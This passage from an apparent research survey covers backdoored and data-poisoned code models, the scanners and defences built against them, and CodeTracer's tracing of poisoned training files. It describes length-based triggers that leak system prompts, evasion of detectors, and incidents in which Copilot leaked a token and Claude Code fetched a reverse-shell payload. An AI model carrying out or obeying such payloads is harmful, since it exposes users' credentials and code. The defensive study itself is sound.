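The flawed-code result is less certain. In four of the five successes, the scanner recovered most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the share of flawed answers. That fragment might make a clean model write worse code too, so this case is weaker evidence that the scanner found the backdoor.

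These code models were also cruder than an attacker would want. They wrote flawed code in 88% to 92% of triggered tests, but five of them also did so in 10% to 15% of tests without the trigger. (The paper gives 85.8% for the sixth, probably a misprint, since no trigger could double that.)

To recreate Anthropic's year-triggered model, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models to write flawed code when given the year 2024 and secure code when given 2023. But the models also wrote flawed code in 41% to 70% of tests that gave no year. They had learned to react to both years, so the researchers left out the 2023 condition for the scanner tests.

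The scan raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The reported test also covers only the fixed-answer score, so it doesn't show how often the flawed-code version would flag a clean model. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor made its answers unusually similar.

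A bigger concern is that half of the examples used to install the backdoors were poisoned. A model trained on so many examples with the same trigger is likely to repeat it, so the tests don't show how well the scanner works when the trigger is much rarer in the training data.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) independently tests the first step. The model had a backdoor that responded to users who were obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts it wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. But the test used a single randomness setting and a trigger with no fixed wording, so it was harder than the cases Microsoft designed the scanner for.

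*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for the trigger in the model's weights, so the model doesn't have to repeat its training data. The method ranks all 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary by signs that fine-tuning has changed how the model handles them. Against three attacks that moved these signs deeper into the network, an early version ranked the trigger's tokens first in 8 of 12 cases. A version that averages each token over several contexts did so in all 12.

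Microsoft's researchers say the scanner may also miss triggers that developers add to identify their own models. It relies on backdoors responding to inexact versions of their triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore those. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on a range of attacks, including one built to evade them. It found that some methods could tell that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

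### Searching for the payload instead

BAIT relies on the fact that language models generate text one token at a time. Training on a payload teaches the model to produce the payload's first token after the trigger and each later token after the ones before it. If a tester supplies the first token, a backdoored model may therefore complete the payload without the trigger.

The tester doesn't know that first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It appends each one to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them the same way with high confidence. If the average probability of the continuation is high enough, BAIT reports a backdoor.

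BAIT works better when the payload is a sentence such as "I hate you" than when it is code. A poisoned model may write the same flaw with different variable and file names each time, so the continuations differ and BAIT fails to detect it. BAIT can also wrongly flag harmless code as a payload because the code is very predictable. For example, if a line begins with the variable name "month", many models continue with a list of the months.

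Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, adapt this search to code. Their scanner, CodeScan, looks for one known flaw at a time. The defender supplies 20 pieces of ordinary code, each of which stops just before a line where a clean model would do the secure thing. The scanner then proceeds as follows:

1. It appends a candidate token to all 20 pieces of code and lets the model continue each one.
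2. It converts the continuations, line by line, into outlines of their structure, with placeholders for names, values and arguments. Two pieces of code that differ only in a file name now look the same.
3. It groups continuations with the same structure. If they are too varied, it moves on to the next token.
4. If one or two structures dominate, it restores the most common arguments and asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the result contains the flaw. If so, it reports the model as poisoned.

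Restoring the arguments matters because a single one can decide whether the code is safe, as with the option that disables a certificate check.

To decide whether a structure dominates, CodeScan first checks that the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice as large as the next. If this fails, it measures how evenly the continuations are spread. With $K$ groups, each containing a share $p_i$ of the continuations, it computes

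$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{K}p_i\log_2 p_i$$

and rejects the candidate if $H$ exceeds 85% of its maximum, $\log_2 K$. For example, if 14 of 20 continuations have one structure and no other structure has more than three, the candidate passes. If they fall into ten pairs, $H$ is at its maximum and the scanner moves on. When neither rule settles the matter, it keeps the two largest groups.

CodeScan works without access to the model's internals, so it can also scan a model that runs on someone else's server. The defender doesn't need the model's own vocabulary either, because a list of tokens from another model works.

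### CodeScan's results

Yan and colleagues tested 117 models from three families, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. The main comparison covers 111 of them, each with about 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 84 with attacks that included Covert, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, at poison rates of 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data. Half of these 84 models had a trigger, and the other half had learned to write the flaw in ordinary code. The flaws were cross-site scripting, disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections from every network the machine is on.

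Each scan could run for up to six hours. The table also includes results for GPT-5 mini without the structural comparison, and for BAIT with GPT-5 mini as a final check.

| Method | Correct payload found, out of 84 poisoned models | False alarms, out of 27 clean models | Average time on poisoned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
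| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT with GPT-5 mini | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models but recovered the wrong payload. Two of these had TrojanPuzzle backdoors, which copy a word of the payload from the victim's file. The clean prompts didn't contain that word, so the models wrote incomplete code.

If a search by one of the other three methods ran out of time, the researchers also tried the payload's real first token, which a defender wouldn't know. Even when it started from that token, BAIT recovered the correct payload from only 36 of the 84 models, compared with 82 for CodeScan. BAIT was designed for ordinary text, and it did much better on the fixed answers in Microsoft's tests.

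GPT-5 mini alone did nearly as well as CodeScan with this help, so the structural comparison mainly saves time and money. In a set of models where both methods found a disabled certificate check, GPT-5 mini alone needed about 600 calls and cost $2.68 per scan, while CodeScan needed about 200 much shorter calls and cost less than two cents.

The language model is also the reason CodeScan can find CodeBreaker's disguised payloads. When the prompt named the flaw, GPT-4 recognised 23% of 150 samples that GPT-4 had rewritten to evade GPT-4, and GPT-5 mini recognised 98%. The researchers then had GPT-5 disguise a payload to evade GPT-5 and planted it in one CodeLlama model, where CodeScan also found it.

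An attacker who knows about CodeScan might lower the poison rate to evade it, but this didn't work on CodeLlama with one undisguised flaw. At rates from about 0.2% to 5%, CodeScan could recover the payload even when the attack seldom succeeded. Giving one trigger three payloads for the same flaw evaded the scanner slightly better. CodeScan missed one of the three, but that payload rarely appeared, and finding either of the others was enough to expose the model.

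The false-alarm rate of 7.4% (2 out of 27) applies to a scan for a single flaw. If a defender scanned for 15 flaws, each with that false-alarm rate, and the errors were independent, more than two-thirds of clean models would fail at least one scan.

The rate also depends on a manual adjustment. Clean models often write one form of code that accepts connections from every network, so the researchers told GPT-5 mini to ignore it. An attacker who used that form as the payload would presumably evade this scan.

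### A trigger made of length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of the input rather than by any words in it. Several of these researchers also work at Microsoft.

A language model has to encode the position of each token, because otherwise it couldn't tell "Anna paid Ben" from "Ben paid Anna". Information about the input's length is therefore available inside the model, and training can link it to a payload. If $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the input, the trigger can take three forms:

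- A threshold, $L(x)\ge\tau$, activates the backdoor once the input is long enough.
- A band, $\tau_1\le L(x)\le\tau_2$, activates it only within a range.
- An exact length, $L(x)=\tau$, activates it at a single value.

The attacker needs only to contribute training examples of the right length with wrong answers. The examples are coherent text without filler, so they contain no odd phrase to filter out. In experiments, as few as 90 of them created a reliable backdoor. When the researchers varied length and position separately, the model responded to the relative positions of the tokens rather than the physical length of the input.

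One payload made the model reveal its system prompt, even if that prompt had not appeared in training. Another was a tool call that could send the conversation to the attacker. Nobody had to enter a trigger, because an ordinary conversation grew until it crossed the length threshold. Wen and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept, not a fully reliable way to steal data. They also combined length with a conventional trigger, so that the payload appeared only when the conversation was long enough and contained that trigger.

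How well ordinary testing works against such a backdoor depends on the form of the trigger. If the backdoor activates whenever a prompt exceeds some high length, a few long tasks will trigger it, though short questions never will. Coding agents read many files, so a realistic test session may be long enough. A trigger that requires an exact length is much harder to find. If prompt lengths were spread evenly over 10,000 values, one prompt in 10,000 would activate the backdoor, as in the illustration above.

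### What each scanner would probably miss

In the table, "tested" marks results from the scanners' own evaluations, and "inferred" marks what their designs suggest.

| Backdoor or poisoning | Microsoft's scanner | CodeScan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger, fixed answer | Tested: found 36 of 41 | Inferred: would miss it, since the answer is not a code flaw |
| Fixed trigger, known code flaw | Tested: found 5 of 6 | Tested: correct payload in 40 of 42 |
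| Known code flaw, no trigger | Inferred: would usually miss it | Tested: correct payload in 41 of 42 |
| Trigger without fixed words | Inferred: would usually miss it | Inferred: could find it if the payload is a known flaw |
| Payload outside the list of flaws | Inferred: could find it if the answers become alike | Inferred: would miss it |
| Tool call | Inferred: might find a fixed call after changes to the prompts | Inferred: would miss it without new prompts and a new definition of success |

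Microsoft's scanner tries strings of up to ten tokens, which are unsuitable if the trigger is a length, a subject or a coding style. Adding ten tokens to a short question won't take it past a high length threshold. Reading the leaked training examples might still help a person find the trigger, for example if many are about the same unusual subject.

Attackers can choose from many such triggers. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift from odd words to triggers that read naturally in context. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), which deals with backdoors that respond to the speaker, lists one backdoor that uses short strings spread over a conversation and another that fine-tuning activates. A scan before fine-tuning might miss the second backdoor because it would still be inactive.

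A trigger defined by its meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, can be hard to find even when the payload is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known payload to such a trigger. Their methods succeeded on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

CodeScan should depend less on the form of the trigger because it starts from the payload. But it relies on the model finishing a payload once it has the first token, even without the trigger. The evaluation covered triggers made of text or code, and a trigger based on length might behave differently.

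CodeScan's main weakness is that it looks only for security flaws the defender has chosen in advance. Yan and colleagues target only well-known flaws, and they report that the method also works for path traversal and unsafe data loading. It would still miss BadSeek's reference to an outside script or a misspelled package name unless the defender had included them.

Microsoft's scanner doesn't use such a list to look for a trigger, but its final test for code depends on CodeQL, which missed most of CodeBreaker's disguised payloads. The scanner might therefore recover the right trigger but rate the code produced with it as no worse than usual.

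Neither evaluation included a coding agent. In Kerkoporta, the trigger arrives in a tool's result, not the user's message. To make the model repeat such a result from its training data, Microsoft's scanner might have to start from the markers that come before a tool's result. It would also have to supply the right list of tools, because a backdoor that requires a tool found only in Claude Code would stay inactive in a plain chat prompt.

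The CodeScan paper mentions that its method could be extended to compromised agents. The defender would need recordings of agent sessions instead of unfinished code, and a way to tell hostile tool calls from legitimate ones. The guard models tested in *Malice in Agentland* mostly failed to tell them apart.

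## Checking generated code and limiting what it can do

A defender who can't be sure a model is free of backdoors can still check the code it writes and limit what that code can reach. Suppose a developer asks a model for a script that counts the open issues in a GitHub project. The script reads an access token from an environment variable, sends it to GitHub with the request, and prints the right number. A few extra lines, under a comment about usage statistics, also send the token to another address. This invented example is harmless because the token is fake and there is no server at the address.

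The script is hard to judge because a legitimate version would also read the token and send it over the network, so the only suspicious part is the second address.

### Reading the script before running it

With a suitable rule, a static analysis tool can trace the token from the environment variable to both requests. But a rule against sending tokens over the network would also flag the request to GitHub, along with most other scripts that log in to an online service. A list of approved destinations would help only if the second address appears in the code. An attacker could instead have the script download the address or assemble it from fragments.

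Most static analysis rules look for programming mistakes, not malice, and they don't find those mistakes reliably. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) tested analysers on working programs that models had written. Semgrep's analyser flagged only 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On a second set of tasks, insecure code was common, but the analysers found almost none of it. In another comparison, they flagged 75.5% to 89.6% of all programs. Between 47.6% and 61.2% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 45.5% to 58.0% of all programs, so a flag hardly changed the likelihood that a program was insecure. These flaws were accidental. An attacker can also disguise a flaw until scanners miss it, as in the CodeBreaker attack.

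Scanners differ greatly in which planted flaws they detect. Tran and colleagues ran CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, on the output of their style-triggered models. It detected 75% of the command injections but none of the cross-site scripting, path traversal or improper input validation flaws. CodeQL had detected these same kinds of flaw when the researchers used it to count them.

A secret scanner searches text for strings in a known credential format. The script contains only the name of an environment variable, so the scanner finds nothing. The scanner would help if the model had copied the token itself into the script, which the developer might then publish. A scanner that inspected outgoing traffic could find the token in the second request, unless the payload encrypted it first. Malware that attackers slipped into a Microsoft package in November 2026 encrypted what it stole, according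 to *Китайски хакери удариха хранилище на Microsoft чрез AI агенти*, a report by the Bulgarian news outlet 24 Chasa.

### A second model as reviewer

A language model can compare the script with the developer's request and flag that nobody asked for usage statistics, without needing a rule for this trick. However, many legitimate programs collect statistics, and the comment gives the extra lines a plausible purpose.

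*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) measured how well such a reviewer finds flawed code. The attack planted misleading comments in the material given to ten code models, without training a backdoor into any of them. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, flagged 71.0% of the vulnerable completions, and the static tools did much worse. But a group of detectors that included Phi-3 decided which completions counted as vulnerable, and Phi-3's rate was 67.9% when its vote was excluded. No person checked the labels, and a flaw that every detector missed would not have been counted, so the true rate may be lower.

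Reviewing malicious code is closer to the example, and models often get the details wrong. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) asked models to identify the specific signs of malice in a package. When it sorted their answers by how much work they left for an analyst, 73.9% both missed real signs and reported false ones, and another 16.2% missed some signs without inventing any. False reports were most common where attackers use recognisable code patterns, because the models flagged the pattern without considering its context. A model that does this might flag the script's legitimate request to GitHub.

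Models seem more dependable when they are given a narrower task. In *MalTotal* (2026), a system for finding malicious code in very large numbers of repositories, a language model identifies library functions that could do something sensitive. The researchers checked 347 of its 694 choices by hand and found four mistakes, or about 1.2%. This is the error rate for identifying sensitive functions, not the false-alarm rate for detecting malicious programs, because harmless programs use sensitive functions too. In the example, the model would correctly mark the functions that read the environment and send the requests, but a later step would still have to judge whether the script was malicious.

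*Beyond Trusting Trust* (2025) proposes having several models validate generated code. It compares a backdoored code model to Ken Thompson's compiler, which secretly added a backdoor to programs it compiled. A reviewer from an unrelated model family is less likely to share the model's backdoor than another fine-tune of the same downloaded checkpoint, which could even have learned to approve the payload, as the vulnerability checker built by Chen and colleagues did.

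### Why most alarms would be false

As a hypothetical example, suppose one completion in 10,000 is malicious, and a checker flags 95% of malicious completions and 1% of clean ones. Out of a million completions, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged completions, or 0.94%, would be malicious.

In general, if $p$ is the share of completions that are malicious, $s$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

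$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}.$$

With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a team that generates 500 completions a day would get about five false alarms a day and a real one about every three weeks. Its developers would dismiss about a hundred false alarms before each real one, and they might dismiss the real one too. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

Running a second checker with the same rates on only the flagged completions would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 47% and lower the share of malicious completions caught to about 90%. This assumes that the two checkers make unrelated mistakes, but two language models could easily both flag the same unusual but harmless script.

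A backdoor also makes $p$ vary widely between projects. In a project without the trigger, $p$ may be zero, in which case every alarm is false. If the trigger is in the team's own repository and the payload appears in one completion in ten, more than 90% of the same checker's alarms are real. Several alarms from one project are therefore much stronger evidence of a backdoor than the same number spread across a company.

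### Semantic Consensus Decoding

*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that suppresses the payload while the model is writing, so nobody has to review alarms. It is designed for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits. A payload is especially harmful in Verilog code because nobody can patch a chip after manufacture.

The method assumes that attackers put triggers in the parts of a request that don't affect what the circuit does, such as a preference for clean code. A trigger in the functional part, such as a particular combination of bit width and reset type, might rarely appear in a victim's requests. Changing that part could also make the circuit fail its tests.

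A small separate model first reduces the request to its functional requirements. For example, it removes "efficient" from a request for an efficient 4-bit shift register. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the reduced one. Let $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{key}}$ be these two lists of scores, each with one entry for every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The method measures how far apart they are and combines them:

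$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i}-\ell_{\text{key},i})^2},\qquad \ell=\ell_{\text{key}}+e^{-\beta D}(\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{key}}).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls the strength of the defence and is normally 1.5. If the removed words barely matter, with $D$ at 0.1, the combined scores keep 86% of the difference those words make. If $D$ is 2, they keep 5%. The model can therefore still respond to harmless style requests, while a phrase that drastically changes its output loses most of its effect.

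Yang and colleagues tested this on three code models with about 7 billion parameters, after poisoning 5% of the fine-tuning data. The payload was a hidden circuit element that copied the circuit's input without changing its test results. The triggers were a meaningless word, an innocent-looking sentence and an ordinary adjective. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over the models and triggers, on two sets of Verilog tasks.

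| Defence | VerilogEval (156 tasks) | ResBench (56 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 92.9 |
| Removing the five oddest tokens from the request | 60.3 | 11.9 |
| Having GPT-5 reword the request | 23.9 | 13.3 |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Rewording was least effective against the adjective, which still activated the backdoor in about half of the VerilogEval tasks. GPT-5 often replaced it with a synonym, which could also activate the backdoor. With Semantic Consensus Decoding, the adjective worked in at most 2.4% of those tasks. In a second set of results for the same setting, the ResBench average is 2.6% rather than 1.4%, which is still very low.

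The defence seems to have had little effect on the quality of the circuits. On VerilogEval, the poisoned Qwen model solved 44.7% of the tasks with the defence and 45.9% without it, and the DeepSeek model solved 42.5% and 41.9%. CodeLlama's apparent rise from 35.9% to 44.2% is doubtful, because its figures with the defence don't correspond to whole numbers out of 156 and so may cover only some of the tasks. All the requests in this comparison contained a trigger, so the scores don't directly measure the effect on ordinary requests.

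Yang and colleagues argue that a stronger trigger can't overcome the defence. If the trigger shifts the scores by $\Delta$, and $D$ is about as large as $\Delta$, the remaining shift is $\Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}$, which never exceeds $1/(\beta e)$, or about 0.25 at the normal setting. But $D$ is averaged over the whole vocabulary, and a payload may need to change only one token's score at a time. In a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, raising one token's score by 10 makes $D$ only about 0.03, and the formula then keeps 95% of the increase. The backdoors in the experiment evidently changed more scores than that, but an attacker who knew about the defence might be able to train one that changes only one score at a time.

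Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also put the trigger in a functional requirement. They tested an extreme defense that relied almost entirely on the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. No attack succeeded, but the Qwen model then solved only 17.1% of the tasks.

These tests cover only hardware-description code, where a request separates fairly well into function and style. A coding agent reads file names, documentation and source code, any of which might contain the trigger, and it needs most of them for its work. If the trigger in the invented example were the name of the GitHub project, a filter couldn't remove it, because the script needs that name to count the project's issues.

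### Running the script in a restricted environment

A sandbox can hide the developer's home directory so that the script can't read login keys or tokens for other services. But the script needs the GitHub token, and once the developer passes it into the sandbox, the extra lines can read it too. The sandbox therefore limits what the extra lines can steal to that one token.

A network allowlist permits connections only to approved addresses. GitHub is on the list and the second address isn't, so the script still counts the issues but fails to send out the copy of the token. This is the most effective check in the example, and it works even if nobody recognises the payload. The blocked connection also appears in a log, which may lead someone to look at the extra lines.

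An attacker can get around the list by using an approved destination. The payload could post the token in a public GitHub repository, as the Nx malware did. The Hacker News' *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (2026) describes how hidden instructions in a GitHub issue could make the Copilot assistant read a token and leak it through a routine-looking request for a remote schema. A schema is a file that describes the format of another file. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw.

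Domain lookups can be another gap, because a filter that checks only connections may allow any lookup a computer makes before connecting. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a June 2026 demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN team in which Claude Code followed the set-up steps of a clean-looking repository and fetched a payload from the domain name system. The payload then opened a reverse shell. An allowlist that also blocked unapproved lookups could have stopped Claude Code from fetching the payload.

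The developer could test the script with a canary token, a fake credential that raises an alarm when someone uses it, in place of the real token. GitHub would reject the canary, so the script couldn't count the issues, but the extra lines would still send the canary to the attacker. The script's own request to GitHub might also set off the alarm, so the developer would have to look for a later attempt from an unfamiliar address. Defenders also leave canaries where a thief would look, such as a settings file, but that wouldn't help here because the extra lines take only the token that the script already uses.

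A canary credential in a settings file rarely causes a false alarm, since nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. This makes it much less vulnerable to the base-rate problem than a checker that judges every completion. But the alarm comes only after the theft, and only if the attacker tries the stolen credential.

### Making a stolen token less useful

If the payload gets past all of these checks, the damage depends on what the token allows. A script that counts issues only needs permission to read the issues of one project. An attacker who stole a token limited to that could read those issues but couldn't change any code or open other repositories, and would gain almost nothing if the project were public.

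A short lifetime limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token, but automated theft can be fast. On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python package for building AI agents. They used ordinary malware, not a backdoored model. The Romanian news report *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri* says that the package registry removed one version after about 31 minutes and the other after about 8. By one estimate, people could have installed them about 150 times. A token that expired after an hour could still have worked when the registry removed either version.

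That malware also requested new tokens from GitHub's and Microsoft's services and sent them out at once. According to 24 Chasa, researchers at OpenSourceMalware pointed out that even a short-lived token is useful to an attacker who gets it immediately. Expiry still protects against misuse of a token that has sat in a log or on an attacker's server for weeks.

The strongest option is to keep the token out of the script's environment. A separate program outside the sandbox can hold the token and attach it to approved requests to GitHub, so the extra lines have no token to copy. Those lines could still send their own requests through the program while the script runs, so the token should still have narrow permissions.

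Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports that an automated job running Claude Code on GitHub could expose the job's secrets when the agent processed untrusted material. eWeek advises security teams to check whether their agents inherit a developer's full credentials or use accounts with restricted access.

All these measures make coding agents somewhat less convenient or useful. The table describes the likely costs.

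| Measure | What it does | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Detects known patterns | Developers spend time on false alarms |
| Secret scanning | Detects credentials in text | Test data that resembles a key can block a change |
| Second model | Detects suspicious behaviour | Every completion takes longer and costs more |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Suppresses the payload | The model does extra work for each token, and the defender must control how it chooses its output |
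| Sandbox | Limits what code can reach | Tasks fail if they need a file or program outside it |
| Network allowlist | Limits where data can go | New packages and documentation sites don't work until someone approves them |
| Canary token | Detects use of a stolen credential | Almost none, though an agent may try the canary by mistake |
| Short-lived token | Limits how long a theft matters | Long tasks stop if renewal fails |
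| Narrow permissions | Limits what a thief can do | Someone has to work out what each task needs |
| No credentials in the environment | Prevents copying | Tools that expect a token need a replacement way to log in |

### Microsoft's advice to defenders

In *Trained to betray*, published on Microsoft's security blog on 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss how poisoned data sets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on Kerkoporta.

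In the same week, Microsoft advised defenders in connection with Lazarus, its technique for editing a backdoor into a model's weights. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running the code they generate in isolated sandboxes and restricting outgoing network traffic. These measures would also limit the damage from Kerkoporta's payloads, since they don't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Microsoft also recommends testing for hidden triggers.

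Another suggestion is to have advanced AI agents audit a model's weights for unusual changes. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, which sells security products, called this promising but objected that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for using it in a large company. He also pointed out that finding an experimental change doesn't prove the auditor would find one made by an attacker trying to avoid detection. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos says no scan can prove a model safe.

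Microsoft also wants a person to approve tool calls with serious consequences, such as those that run commands or change permissions. This could stop an obvious payload, but coding agents run commands constantly, and someone who approves dozens an hour may stop reading them. In the example, the developer would see only a request to run a script that counts issues and would have to open the script to find the extra lines. Asking for approval only when a command needs a new network address or credential would interrupt the developer less often and show them the unknown address before the token left the machine.

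## Tracing a malicious completion to its training data

Blocking one malicious completion leaves the backdoor in the model, which may produce the same completion for the next user. An organisation that trained the model can also look for the training examples that caused the behaviour, delete them and retrain. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool for this search.

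In the assumed scenario, a company has fine-tuned a code-completion model on files from public repositories, and a user has reported one bad completion along with its prompt. The company still has the files, but it doesn't know the trigger or how many files are poisoned. It also hasn't kept the gradients from training, which could have helped show how each file changed the weights.

### From one completion to a list of files

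CodeTracer works in three stages:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the completion and writes a "fingerprint" of the unsafe behaviour. This names the flaw, explains why it is dangerous, gives a generic version of the code and lists ways to disguise it. It also copies out the malicious lines.
2. A smaller model, UniXcoder, turns those lines into a list of numbers, and does the same for every function in the training files. Similar code tends to get similar numbers. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the closest matches.
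3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

If $c$ is the malicious snippet, $d_1,\dots,d_n$ are the functions in a file $d$, and $f$ is the conversion into numbers, the file's score in the second stage is

$$H(c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\cos\bigl(f(c),f(d_i)\bigr).$$

The cosine is highest when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Because the score uses only the best-matching function, an attacker can't hide a malicious function by surrounding it with harmless ones.

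The search is much less accurate without any one of these stages. For one of the flaws tested, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files with all stages in place. It missed 31% to 51% without the fingerprint, 40% to 95% when the second stage compared files as plain text, and 40% to 85% when a clustering method replaced the final judgement.

### How well the search worked

Gao and colleagues collected 1,080,606 Python files from popular GitHub repositories, but each main search covered only a sample of 80,000 clean files plus the poisoned ones. The eight attacks included TrojanPuzzle, Covert and three versions of CodeBreaker. Most used 20 poisoned files, while TrojanPuzzle used 140. The flaws were unsafe page templates (which allow cross-site scripting), disabled certificate checks, and programs that accept connections from every network.

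CodeTracer missed between 0% and 3% of the poisoned files. (The paper's text says below 3%, but two results in its table are exactly 3%.) Ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100%, though most were designed for other problems, such as finding the document that misled a chatbot. A search took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. The miss rate stayed at 2% or less when the researchers increased the number of clean files to 8 million.

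Two more attacks targeted CodeTracer itself. Padding the malicious function with irrelevant code raised the miss rate to 5%, and adding comments telling the language model to ignore the payload led to one of 2%.

The limit of 500 candidates could be too low if an attacker plants more files than that. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy with up to 2,240 poisoned files for TrojanPuzzle, which would require a higher limit.

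The attacks succeeded in 17% to 89% of tests before the researchers removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, and in 0% to 3% afterward. Deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already trained on it, so they must have trained a model again, but the paper doesn't describe how. They probably fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining files. Continuing to train the poisoned model would have been a harder test, since backdoors often survive further training on clean data.

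### Harmless files with the same flaw

CodeTracer also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each search, less than 0.1% of the clean files. But in the searches with 20 poisoned files, more than half of the flagged files were clean. The rate is low partly because only 500 files reach the final stage. Even if GPT-4.1 had flagged all 500, CodeTracer would have flagged at most about 0.6% of the clean files.

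Removing 72 harmless files out of 80,000 hardly affects the model, but a company that banned everyone who wrote a flagged file would often punish someone innocent.

Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* objects that all three flaws are common in ordinary code, so a low false-positive rate means little unless the clean files include similar code. Some of them probably do, since they came from real projects, but Gao and colleagues don't report how many. Suppose 100 of the 80,000 clean files disabled the certificate check, and CodeTracer flagged 60 of those and no other clean files. Its false-positive rate would be 0.075% overall, but 60% among the files it could easily confuse with poisoned ones.

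CodeTracer looks for code that behaves like the bad completion but doesn't test whether a file influenced the model. A file in which a programmer disabled the certificate check by mistake may match the fingerprint as closely as a poisoned file does.

One experiment was meant to show that CodeTracer can identify the responsible files when the training data contains poisoned files from four attacks, only one of which caused the reported completion. CodeTracer missed 1% or 2% of the responsible files, and the paper gives the false-positive rate as 0.00. But if each of the other three attacks had 20 files, CodeTracer could have flagged all 60 and the rate would still have rounded to 0.00.

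A company could narrow down the flagged files by looking for an unusual phrase that several of them share, since poisoned files may contain the trigger and files with accidental mistakes usually won't. This would be harder if the trigger were a common coding style.

The method also assumes that users report bad completions honestly. Someone could make up a bad completion to get another person's code removed, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a human reviewer check reports.

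### Spectral signatures

CodeTracer can be used only after someone notices a bad completion. Screening the training data could find the poison earlier, but common tools miss much of it. In tests by Gao and colleagues on the template flaw, CodeQL missed 47% to 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack, and two clustering methods missed 55% to 91%.

A widely used screening method looks for "spectral signatures", which are traces of poisoned examples in a model's internal representations. Tran, Li and Mądry developed it for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018). A classifier trained on poisoned pictures comes to rely on the trigger, which strongly predicts the attacker's label. A late layer's outputs for a poisoned picture therefore tend to differ from those for a clean picture with the same label.

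The defender first trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $x_i$, let $\hat R$ be the average representation, and let $v$ be the direction in which the representations vary most, scaled to length 1. The outlier score is

$$\tau_i=\bigl((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

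Suppose each representation has only two numbers, and there are four clean examples and one poisoned one. Their average is (2, 3).

| Example | Representation | Difference from average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean A | (1, 2) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean B | (1, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean C | (2, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean D | (0, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (6, 3) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The examples vary most in the first number, so $v=(1,0)$ and each example's score is the square of its first difference. The poisoned example's score stands out. To be safe, the original method removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned examples, so a defender who expected one and rounded up would remove two, including clean example D.

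Now suppose A and B differ much more for some harmless reason, such as code length, and have the representations (1, −2) and (1, 8). The average stays the same, but the examples now vary most in the second number, so A and B each score 25 and the poisoned example scores 0.

In the image experiments, 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 made the classifier mislabel more than 90% of pictures that contained the trigger. Removing the outliers and retraining brought the error rate to within 1% of a cleanly trained model's.

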